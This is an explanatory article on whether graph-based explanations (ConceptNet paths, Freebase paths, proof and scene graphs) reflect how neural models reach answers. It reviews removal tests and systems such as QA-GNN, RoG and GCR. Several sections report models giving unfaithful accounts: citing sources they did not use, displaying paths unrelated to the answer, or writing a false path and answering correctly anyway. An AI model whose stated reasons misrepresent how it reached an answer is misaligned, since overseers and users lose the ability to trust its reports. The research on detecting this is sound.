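# Knowledge graphs, proof graphs and scene graphs as explanations of neural model outputs

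## What knowledge graphs, proof graphs and scene graphs are, and when one explains an answer

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines between them (edges). Many artificial intelligence systems display a graph beside an answer. It may be a knowledge graph, which holds facts about the world, a proof graph, which shows how a conclusion follows from facts and rules, or a scene graph, which maps the objects in an image. Developers offer these graphs as explanations of why the system gave one answer and not another. Whether a graph explains an answer depends on the part it played in producing that answer, which readers can't determine from the graph alone.

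Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training on examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text, and it writes a whole answer by doing this repeatedly. Its parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights, without any facts supplied in the input. Developers often add retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages or facts and places them in the model's input along with the question. Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

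Most language models use a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network computes a set of numbers that determine how much every other word contributes to the next stage of processing. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, cites several studies as evidence against treating the largest numbers as the reasons for the answer. That reading probably fails because the network has already mixed the words together by the time it applies these numbers, so a large value at the position of "British" does not measure the contribution of that word alone.

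A graph neural network works directly on graphs. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every node and updates it in rounds. In each round, the network sends a message along every edge, multiplies each message by a coefficient, and combines the messages arriving at each node to compute that node's new vector. After two rounds, a node's vector contains information from nodes two edges away.

### The three kinds of graph

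A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The subject and object are nodes, usually people, places or things, and the relation is a labelled edge between them. Two triples are enough to get from a film to its director's nationality:

```
The King's Speech --directed by--> Tom Hooper --nationality--> British
```

A path is a series of triples like this that links something in the question to the answer. People and import programs build the graph long before anyone asks the question, and it can be very large. Freebase, which much of the research uses, holds about 88 million entities and 126 million triples, according to Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. It also lacks readable names for many entities, which appear only as codes, so the actor Adrien Brody may appear as "m.0f4vbz",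 according to Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*.

In a proof graph the nodes are statements and rules. Here is a proof from two facts and one rule:

```
Fact 1: The wire is metal. -----------------+


+--> Rule: If something is metal and
Fact 2: The wire touches the battery. ------+          touches the battery, it conducts.

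Conclusion: The wire conducts.
```

*PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) answers true-or-false questions about short lists of English facts and rules. In its proof graphs, an edge from a fact to a rule means that the rule uses the fact, and an edge from one rule to another means that the second uses the first one's conclusion. The graphs can also include a special node for "negation as failure". If nothing in the list leads to "The bald eagle is kind", the proof may treat "The bald eagle is not kind" as true. This convention would be unsafe in Freebase, where a missing triple often means only that nobody entered it. A logic program can build a proof graph by search, a person can write one out, or a neural network can predict it, as PROVER does.

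A scene graph describes one image. Its nodes are objects with attributes, and its edges are relations such as positions and actions:

```
cup (white) --on--> table (wooden)
```

The form is the same as a knowledge-graph triple, but the scope differs: "cup on table" holds for this photograph and perhaps no other. According to Chang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs*, the researchers who first defined scene graphs formally made theirs by hand. Today a program usually does it in stages. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a classifier then picks a relation for each pair. The probability of the whole graph is a product:

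P(graph | image) = P(boxes | image) × P(objects | boxes, image) × P(relations | objects, boxes, image)

Mistakes therefore accumulate. If each of the three stages is right 90 per cent of the time when the earlier stages are right, a finished triple is right about 73 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues give the example of a dog sitting inside a car, which a classifier may wrongly record as a dog driving the car.

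### Four places a graph can have

A system may compute its answer from a graph. A database query over the two film triples returns "British" because those triples are there, and it would return nothing if someone deleted the second one, so the answer depends on the graph. The graph can still be wrong, and if the detector mistook the cup for a bowl, a flawless procedure will report a bowl. DeYoung and colleagues describe the equivalent arrangement for text, in which one network selects snippets and a second network makes the decision from those snippets alone. They count the snippets as faithful by construction. This design shows which words the second network received, but not how it used them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are stricter, and hold that a claim of built-in interpretability needs testing like any other.

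A developer may instead give the graph to the model as input, typically through retrieval. This guarantees that the facts were available but not that the model used them, because the retrieved triples are only part of a prompt and, as Liu and colleagues stress, the language model still generates the answer. They describe a system that must list American directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. It finds candidate directors in the graph but relies on the model's parametric knowledge to check their nationality, so it can keep Tom Hooper, who is British, on the list. A reader who saw the path from the award to Hooper would find no error in it, because the path doesn't include his nationality.

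In many recent systems the model writes the graph itself, as a path or a proof. Text written before the answer can influence it, because a language model builds each word on the words so far, but text written afterwards cannot. The size of that influence has to be measured. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve openly available models write a checklist, query or execution trace and then give an answer, on tasks where a fixed rule determines which answer each structure implies. They then edited the structure and had the models answer again. On a fact-checking task, the models' answers agreed with their own checklists about 72 per cent of the time, but agreed both before and after the edit only about 49 per cent of the time. For the largest model on a code-tracing task, the figures were 74 and 16 per cent.

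Part of that second drop may reflect skill, since a model that can work out a program's output from the code has good reason to disregard a falsified trace. But in that case the answer did not depend on the trace. When Somov and colleagues handed the last step to an external tool that calculated the answer from the structure, the gap largely disappeared. In effect, the answer was now computed from the graph the model had written.

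Finally, a separate method may recover a graph after the model has answered. Nguyen and colleagues match each sentence of a chain of thought to the most similar triple in Freebase, then check whether the triples connect the question to the answer. If they do, the model's text can be matched to true facts, but this isn't evidence of what happened inside the network. Explanations of graph neural networks are usually recovered afterward too. The network computes its answer from the full graph, which may have thousands of edges, so a second program searches for a small subgraph to display. That subgraph is a post-hoc explanation and needs its own test.

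### Grounded, faithful and plausible

An explanation is grounded if its facts are in the graph, text or image it cites. It is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it shows what the model's answer depended on. Researchers still disagree on how to define faithfulness formally (*RFEval*, 2026), and in practice they test for it through the model's behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can assess an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness, since anyone who could see how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Checking whether an explanation makes its users more accurate does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever it is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even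 though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. They worry most about cases such as a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the actual grounds. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Germany, a retrieval program supplies triples, and the system displays this path with its answer:

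```
Germany --capital--> Berlin
```

A language model can produce "Berlin" without a graph, and it may have done so here, even though the path is true and appears in the graph. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the same question, with documents instead of triples, to illustrate what they call post-rationalization, in which the model answers from its weights and then attaches a source that happens to match. The output looks the same whether or not the model used the source. In the paper, a citation is faithful only if the source supports the statement and has a causal effect on it.

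*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how closely a model's citations are tied to its sources. A small language model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger article in place, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9 and 15 per cent of citations moved to the text with the planted words, as did about 3 per cent on a fourth set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the figure measures how many citations planted words can move, and the answer about Ledger may still have come from the right article. The experiment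 shows that a model can cite a passage because its wording matches the answer, even if the model didn't use that passage to produce it. Three models with further training that rewarded correct answers did no better.

In research on knowledge graphs, "faithful" often means only "grounded". Nguyen and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful when its steps form a path in Freebase from the question to the answer. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the word for the paths their system writes, which are restricted to paths in the graph. The "Faithful-F1" score of Liu and colleagues combines accuracy with a measure of grounding. The Berlin path meets these standards regardless of how the model reached its answer.

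### Testing an explanation by removal

The usual test is an intervention: change the evidence and see what happens to the answer. Evidence is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it yields the same answer on its own. Since most models attach a probability to each possible answer, DeYoung and colleagues turn both ideas into differences. Let p be the probability of the model's original answer:

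necessity score = p(with all the evidence) − p(with the explanation removed)

sufficiency score = p(with all the evidence) − p(with only the explanation kept)

They call the first score "comprehensiveness". For graph neural networks, the same two quantities are called Fid+ and Fid− (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, 2023). A faithful explanation should have a high necessity score and a sufficiency score near zero. A negative necessity score means that the model became more confident when the supposed reasons were removed.

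In this example, two models answer the question "What nationality is the director of *The King's Speech*?" using five retrieved triples, two of which form the path to the answer. Model A has no parametric knowledge of the film, while model B has plenty. The probabilities of "British" below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All five triples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Path removed | 0.30 | 0.88 |
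| Only the path kept | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Necessity score | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency score | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Model A relied on the path, but Model B, which hardly used it, has the better sufficiency score because it would answer "British" whatever was left in the prompt. A good sufficiency score means little without a comparison, such as a run with no triples. DeYoung and colleagues use randomly chosen words as their comparison. On film reviews, removing the words that one explanation method ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words.

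Removal can also mislead, because the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model trained to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator who "removes" a word by replacing it with a blank symbol that never occurred in training. Every score then relies on the model's output for the blank, which no training data shaped and which depends a good deal on the weights' random starting values. Graphs have the same problem. In a standard collection of molecules that Zheng and colleagues cite, the accepted reason why a molecule causes mutations is a small chemical group, just two edges of the graph. To test sufficiency, the evaluator must feed that two-edge fragment to a network trained only on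 whole molecules. If the prediction collapses, the explanation may be wrong, or the fragment may be too unlike the training molecules.

Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by also training the model on inputs with most of their words removed, which lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The loss is small, but only whoever trains the model can use this method, and the scores then describe the model with the altered training. Zheng and colleagues keep the model unchanged and randomise the removal instead. The problem is probably milder for a language model with triples in its prompt, since a text of three triples is about as ordinary as a text of five.

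In graph neural networks, "removing an edge" has no settled meaning. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting the edge from silencing the message it carries. Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours, which gives 6. Deleting the first two edges changes the average to 9. Silencing them gives 3, because the network still divides by three. The two operations give the same result in networks that simply add messages, but can differ in networks whose coefficients depend on the number of neighbours or on attention. For networks of this second kind, the comparison between two rankings of the edges depended on the operation used in 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that Di Mauro and colleagues could assess, so a published score is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify the operation.

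Redundancy causes a different kind of error. Suppose the film example had a sixth triple, stating that Hooper is a citizen of the United Kingdom. Removing either the nationality triple or the citizenship triple would then leave Model A's probability for "British" at 0.90, so each would have a necessity score of zero. Removing both would lower the probability to 0.30. An evaluator who tested one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. This happens on a large scale in written reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the individual steps in models' solutions to mathematics problems could be removed, one at a time, without changing the answer, but this does not mean that they could all be removed together.

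Keeping only the explanation also fails to reveal the omission. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the internal workings of a small language model, considers a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the output. An explanation that includes only one reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly but omits half of what the model uses. The study proposes removing the same parts from the explanation and the full model, for every possible selection of parts, and requiring that the two still behave alike. Twenty facts give more than a million selections, so in practice researchers test a sample.

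## Commonsense questions answered with paths from ConceptNet

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph of everyday facts, such as (ice, has property, cold). Starting in 2019, researchers connected it to language models, hoping to answer commonsense questions better and to explain each answer with a path through the graph. In these systems, the ConceptNet facts are part of the model's input. Afterwards, a program displays the path with the largest attention weight in the model.

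The usual tests were two sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions written around ConceptNet entities, with five options each. OpenBookQA has 5,957 questions about elementary science, with four options each.

### From a question to a displayed path

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, set the pattern for the systems that followed. KagNet pairs the question with one option at a time, computes a score for the pair, and chooses the option with the highest score. It works in five steps:

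1. It matches words to ConceptNet entries. In "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" it finds "watch tv" and "pain", but also "sort", which is no help.
2. It extracts a subgraph by searching for paths of up to three triples between the question's concepts and the option's concepts. It then discards paths made of implausible triples, which leaves about two thirds of them.
3. It encodes the subgraph. A graph neural network updates the concept vectors, another network turns each path into a vector, and attention weights set how much each path contributes to a single vector for the whole subgraph.
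4. It scores the option, using both the subgraph and a vector that a language model computes from the text of the question and option.
5. To explain the answer, it picks the pair of concepts with the highest attention weight and shows the top-weighted path or two between them.

Listing paths is slow, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, introduced a network called MHGRN that sends messages along whole paths without listing them one by one. It places the text vector s beside the graph vector g and feeds both to a small scoring network:

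score(question, option) = MLP(s, g)

To display a path, a program takes the option concept and the path length with the highest weights, then finds the top-weighted path of that length ending at that concept. For a question about a child sitting at a desk, Feng and colleagues give this path as natural evidence for the answer "schoolroom":

```
child --at location--> classroom --synonym--> schoolroom
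```

The formula for the weight of a path uses the text, the sequence of relations, and whether the concept at each end comes from the question, the option or neither. It does not use the concepts themselves. If ConceptNet also had a path from "desk" to "schoolroom" with the same two relations but a different concept in the middle, that path would get the same weight. The attention weights therefore can't be the reason "classroom" appears in the explanation and the other concept doesn't.

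*QA-GNN* (2021) mixes text and graph more closely. It adds a node that represents the question and answer option together, and links it to the concepts they mention. The language model rates how relevant each concept is. The graph neural network then passes messages between all the nodes for several rounds. The final score depends on the text vector, the added node and a summary of the graph.

In all three systems, information from the text reaches the final score without passing through any ConceptNet fact. A language model that would answer correctly without the graph can therefore override it or compensate for its faults. Lin and colleagues' results offer a hint of this. KagNet raised accuracy on the official CommonsenseQA test from 56.7 to 58.9 per cent with the language model BERT-Large, but accuracy on the development questions rose only from 77.47 to 77.56 per cent with RoBERTa, a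 stronger model. Lin and colleagues offered one worked example as evidence that the paths explain the answers, and Feng and colleagues offered two. Neither team removed a path to see whether the answer changed.

### Altering every edge

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained MHGRN on the original ConceptNet with a small text encoder (BERT-Base), froze its weights, and tested it again after altering every edge of the graph. They altered the graph in five ways, four of which follow simple rules. For the fifth they used reinforcement learning, in which a program learned by trial and reward to replace relations with implausible ones. The reward was higher the closer MHGRN's answers stayed to the correct ones. A separate model that rates the plausibility of triples gave the original graph for CommonsenseQA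 an average score of 0.94 and this fifth version 0.31.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.41 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.21 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between random edges | 53.42 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced by the least plausible ones | 52.22 | 67.6 |
| Edges redirected to unconnected concepts | 52.22 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.6 |
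| Relations replaced by reinforcement learning | 55.52 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.99 | 66.4 |

(The CommonsenseQA figures here and below, unless marked otherwise, come from 1,241 questions that Lin and colleagues set aside from the training data, because the official test answers are not public.)

Raman and colleagues conclude that such models don't use the graph as a person would. The OpenBookQA results strongly support this conclusion. MHGRN scored almost as well with ten edges left as with the whole of ConceptNet, and the 0.4-point difference amounts to two of the 500 test questions. Even with the graph vector set to zero, MHGRN kept 4.4 points of its six-point advantage over the text-only model. Most of that advantage therefore can't come from facts the graph supplies at test time. It probably comes from a difference in how the two models were trained.

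On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations erased the whole gain, even when only 60 per cent of the edges had their relations replaced. MHGRN's accuracy on this dataset therefore did depend on the graph. Only the graph altered by reinforcement learning kept some of the gain, 2.1 of 3.8 points. The program that altered it was rewarded for keeping accuracy high, and may have found labels that happen to push MHGRN toward correct answers. The model can thus be nearly as accurate with a graph full of false statements as with a true one, if someone searches for the right false statements. This still weakens the case for treating the displayed paths as explanations, since a model that gains from a nonsensical relation isn't using its meaning.

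Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model can score 67.6 per cent before and after an alteration while getting different questions right. Raman and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed.

They also asked people to judge the paths. Three raters saw MHGRN's top path for each option of 30 questions that it had answered correctly, and rated whether the path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and option. One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The original graph gave "print, antonym, handwritten" and the altered graph gave "print, not desires, handwritten". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were:

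| | Makes sense | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, original graph | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA, altered graph | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA, original graph | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA, altered graph | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Agreement between the raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), so the small differences in the table mean little. The paths to wrong options may also have lowered the relevance scores. But the ratings for the original graph are so low that the paths are not even plausible explanations.

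### A module that only counts edges

If the meaning of the facts isn't needed, something else about the graph must be raising accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN Is a Counter?*, looked for it by pruning, which sets a network's unneeded weights to zero. They retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a method that adds noise to each weight and removes the weights that are small relative to the noise. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, from 73.41 to 73.57 per cent for QA-GNN and from 71.11 to 72.66 for MHGRN.

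In all three networks, the layers that read the initial concept vectors lost almost all their weights in pruning. These vectors identify the concept each node stands for, so the pruned networks could barely distinguish "schoolroom" from "library". The layers that read the types of nodes and relations kept many more of their weights. In QA-GNN, the layers that compute attention weights were pruned much more heavily than the layer that computes the content of the messages. This casts doubt on explanations chosen by attention weight, since the network hardly depended on those weights being informative.

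Wang and colleagues then built a module called Graph Soft Counter from what was left. It stores one number per edge and one per node, instead of the long vectors the other networks store. A small network assigns each edge a value between 0 and 1 based only on its relation and the types of the nodes at its ends. All node values start at zero. In each of two rounds, the module adds each node's value to its outgoing edges, then sets each node's value to the sum of its incoming edges. The graph's score is the final value of a context node linked to every concept in the question and option. The system adds this score to the score from the text.

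Take a question about where a child would sit at a desk, with these invented subgraphs for two options:

```
Option 1:   child --at location--> schoolroom <--at location-- desk

Option 2:   child                  library    <--at location-- desk
```

Suppose that links to the context node have the value 0.1 and "at location" links have the value 0.5, in both directions. For "schoolroom", the first round gives:

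- child: 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6
- desk: 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6
- schoolroom: 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1

In the second round, the context node adds these values to its own links: (0.1 + 0.6) + (0.1 + 0.6) + (0.1 + 1.1) = 2.6. For "library", the concept values are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the same sum gives 1.6. The difference of 1.0 comes from the one extra edge, counted from both ends. If the language model scored "schoolroom" at 3.0 and "library" at 3.4, the totals would be 5.6 and 5.0, and the count would change the answer from "library" to "schoolroom". The count doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so a question about fish and hooks would get the same graph scores if its edges had the same pattern.

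This module did better than the large ones when Wang and colleagues added each of them to RoBERTa-Large:

| Graph module | Parameters | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.01 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |

Graph Soft Counter answered about 13 more CommonsenseQA questions correctly than QA-GNN, and led by 0.1 points on the official test. A still simpler version, which counts how often each type of edge occurs and uses a small network to turn the counts into a score, reached 74.13% accuracy. Graph Soft Counter also did best with only the concepts named in the question and answer option. Adding the intermediate concepts needed for paths longer than one step did not help.

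Because a model that only counts edges can match the accuracy of MHGRN and QA-GNN, good accuracy is no longer evidence that a system reasons along the paths it displays. The two networks may still use the meaning of a path, and Wang and colleagues say only that the larger modules may be doing something as simple as counting.

Wang and colleagues call their module highly interpretable because anyone can print its edge values and trace a score back to them, though this works only for the graph's share of the score. A high value also doesn't mean that an edge affected the choice of answer. The highest values they list belong to edges between two concepts in the question, such as 0.96 for a reversed "desires" edge. Those edges are normally the same for every option, so they raise all the scores equally. An "is" edge from an option concept to a question concept has a value of only 0.31 but can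 decide the answer.

### Graphs from the wrong questions

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argue that graph-based explanations from this kind of system are inherently incomplete, because the text encoder does some of the reasoning and no subset of ConceptNet edges can show that part. To measure how much reasoning the graph network does, they shuffled the subgraphs so that each question got another question's subgraph. If the graph network did most of the reasoning, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 20 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 25 per cent on OpenBookQA.

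| | CommonsenseQA, own graph | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, own graph | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| MHGRN | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| QA-GNN, text route closed | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, text route closed | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

In the upper two rows, none of the differences between own and shuffled graphs is statistically significant over ten training runs. This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues, who could erase MHGRN's gain on CommonsenseQA by altering the graph, but the set-ups differ. Aglionby and Teufel retrained the model for each condition, so a model with shuffled graphs could learn to disregard them, whereas Raman and colleagues trained the model on good graphs and altered the graphs afterwards. Aglionby and Teufel also used the stronger RoBERTa-Large, which leaves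 less for a graph to add. Their result shows that the systems can do without relevant facts, but it is weaker evidence that a system trained with relevant facts doesn't use them.

For the lower two rows, they removed the text vector from the final score and stopped training the text encoder. The gap between own and shuffled graphs is then significant in three of the four comparisons, so the answers now depend on the graph, and an explanation drawn from it could be more faithful. But QA-GNN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls from 70 to 30 per cent, and MHGRN's is barely above chance.

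Because of the doubts about attention weights, Aglionby and Teufel also recommend explanation methods designed to be faithful, such as GraphMask, which learns which edges a network does not need. Researchers have applied learned masks to medical graphs as well.

### Training the graph network to agree with the whole model

Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, accept that the paths are unfaithful and try to repair them without losing accuracy. They give two reasons why the paths don't reflect how the system reaches its predictions. During training, the language model compensates for the graph network, which stays weak because the system gets the answer right without it. The graph network may also predict correctly from an incidental feature of the graph, such as the edge counts they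 cite from Wang and colleagues.

Their measure, LM-KG Fidelity, tests how well the graph network can stand in for the whole model. They mask the text encoder's contribution wherever it mixes with the graph, leave everything else as it is, and count how often the answer stays the same:

fidelity = (questions on which the full and masked models agree) / (all questions)

They then add this goal to the training, in a method called LKDA:

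training loss = error on the answers + λ × difference between the two models' probabilities

The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the full and masked models give every option the same probability, and λ sets how much it counts. They tried the method on QA-GNN, on MHGRN, and on GreaseLM, a successor to QA-GNN that mixes text and graph at more points. The test results before and after were:

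| | Fidelity, CommonsenseQA | Fidelity, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 → 98.7 | 45.5 → 98.0 | 73.3 → 73.4 | 70.4 → 80.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 → 98.0 | 62.7 → 99.6 | 74.2 → 74.2 | 71.6 → 82.4 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 → 95.0 | 73.0 → 97.4 | 71.1 → 71.2 | 67.4 → 66.6 |

The starting figures confirm the earlier criticism more directly, because they compare answers question by question. Without the text, QA-GNN gave its usual answer to only two in five CommonsenseQA questions. The final figures are harder to interpret. High fidelity is almost guaranteed, because the training rewards agreement between the same two models that the measure compares. A model that agrees with QA-GNN on 98.7 per cent of questions must also answer at least 72 per cent correctly, whereas QA-GNN answered 30 per cent correctly when Aglionby and Teufel blocked its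 text route.

That gap may arise because the graph network still receives information from the text. Zhai and colleagues leave the node features in place when they mask the text encoder, and they describe computing those features by passing the question and option through RoBERTa-Large. The nodes may therefore contain much of the language model's encoding of the question, in which case the graph network's agreement with the full model would not show that either one relies on ConceptNet facts. Repeating the shuffled-graph test on a model trained with LKDA would help settle this, but Zhai and colleagues don't report one.

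Zhai and colleagues ran a removal test in which they masked nodes in the last layer of the graph network, starting with those that had the highest attention weights. With a tenth of the nodes masked, the accuracy of the original QA-GNN hardly changed, which is evidence against treating its displayed paths as explanations. The version trained with LKDA lost around 10 per cent, and its accuracy fell faster when nodes were masked in order of attention than at random. So after this training the attention weights carry some information about which nodes matter. But the test measures average accuracy after masking groups of nodes, so it doesn't establish that the single path a user sees was necessary for a particular answer. Zhai and colleagues also list the lack of a user study as a limitation.

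Researchers have since made the same diagnosis of systems in which a language model does the reasoning. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) attributes unfaithful reasoning to a mismatch between the structure of the graph and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and again proposes training the two to agree. Liu and colleagues grade each answer by whether it came from the graph entirely, partly or not at all. Others now remove facts from the input of current language models and check whether the answer changes.

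## Language models that write a Freebase path before answering

In the ConceptNet systems, a program picked out a path after the answer was settled. From 2023, researchers also tried having a language model write a path, or an outline of one, before answering. They usually test this approach on two sets of questions about Freebase. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) has 1,628 test questions, most of which need one or two triples, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) has 3,531, which need up to four.

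### Planning the relations first

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called RoG that works in three stages. One example question is "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?"

1. The model writes a plan, which is a sequence of relations without any entities. Here it is "first-level division of", then "form of government".
2. A search program starts at Northern District, follows those relations through Freebase, and returns every path that fits. It finds one that runs through Israel to "Parliamentary system".
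3. The same model reads the question and the retrieved paths, then writes an answer and an explanation.

The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible plans:

P(answer | question, graph) = Σ P(plan | question) × P(answer | question, plan, graph)

Relations change less often than facts about particular entities, so a plan still works after someone updates the graph. Luo and colleagues taught a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to write plans, using the shortest paths in Freebase between the entities in each training question and its answer. The shortest path isn't always the one that justifies the answer.

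In RoG, the model writes the plan but receives the facts as input. These facts clearly matter on average. Without any paths, the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, fell from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP and from 56.2 to 33.8 on CWQ. Adding RoG's paths to the prompt of ChatGPT, which had not been trained on them, raised its accuracy on WebQSP from 66.8 to 81.5 per cent. Paths from random plans reduced F1 to 35.2 on WebQSP, but on CWQ they gave 37.6, slightly better than no paths, although Luo and colleagues report that random paths were worse than none.

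Averages like these don't show which answers depended on a path. Asked where the winners of the 1946 World Series have their home stadium, RoG retrieved two paths with the same relations. Both ran through the St. Louis Cardinals, but one ended at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly answered "Busch Stadium" and cited the first path as its reason. Nothing in the two paths favours either stadium, so the choice probably came from the model's parametric knowledge.

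Researchers also quote an error rate of 33 per cent for RoG. The figure comes from *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024), which examined the paths RoG generated for WebQSP and found that 67 per cent of the steps were valid. The other 33 per cent either had a formatting error or did not exist in Freebase, and the figure doesn't separate the two. It is also a share of steps, not of paths. The errors must be in what the model itself writes, not in the paths from the second stage, because the search program returns only paths that exist in Freebase. If the model writes a plan that matches nothing in Freebase, the search retrieves nothing.

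### A tree that contains only real paths

In a later system, graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), Luo and colleagues made it impossible for the model to write a path that isn't in the graph. A program collects every path of up to two triples that starts from an entity in the question and writes each one as a line of text. It then splits the lines into tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time, and stores them in a prefix tree called a KG-Trie. Lines that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they differ. Part of the tree for the Northern District question might look like this, with the side branches added for illustration:

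```
Northern District
  |-- first-level division of --> Israel
  |       |-- form of government --> Parliamentary system
  |       |-- official language --> Hebrew
  |
  |-- contains --> Nazareth
```

At every token, the program multiplies the model's probability by a factor C. This is 1 if the text so far is still the beginning of a line in the tree, and 0 if it isn't:

P(path | question) = Π P(token | question, earlier tokens) × C(token | earlier tokens)

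Suppose the model has written "Northern District, first-level division of", and its probabilities for the next word are 0.6 for "Ireland" and 0.3 for "Israel". No line in the tree continues with "Ireland", so the program sets that word's probability to zero and the model writes "Israel". The tree then allows "form of government" or "official language", and the choice depends on the model's probabilities. After "form of government", the tree allows only one continuation, so the model must write "Parliamentary system" even if it gave "Presidential system" a higher probability. The program then lifts the constraint, and the model can write any provisional answer.

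A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, trained for this task, writes ten paths in this way, each with a provisional answer. A second, general-purpose model reads all ten and gives the final answer. The scores are:

| | WebQSP, hits (%) | CWQ, hits (%) | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 34.7 | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| RoG | 85.7 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| GCR, answers from ChatGPT | 92.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 60.9 |
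| GCR, answers from GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 75.8 | 74.1 | 61.7 |

GCR's hits score counts a question as correct if any of the system's answers is right, whereas RoG's is based only on the first answer. GCR's lead is smaller on F1, which is the fairer comparison.

### Real paths and unrelated answers

With the constraint in place, every correct answer necessarily came with a path that exists in Freebase, because the tree is made from Freebase. When Luo and colleagues switched the constraint off, the hit rate on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1 per cent of the correct answers came with a real path, so the constraint had improved the explanations far more than the accuracy.

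For example, without the constraint, the model wrote a path stating that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, but then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the constraint, it wrote a path with the correct birthplace and answered "Mobile" again. A reader who saw only the second output would naturally assume that the model based its answer on the path, but the model had given the same answer after writing a false path.

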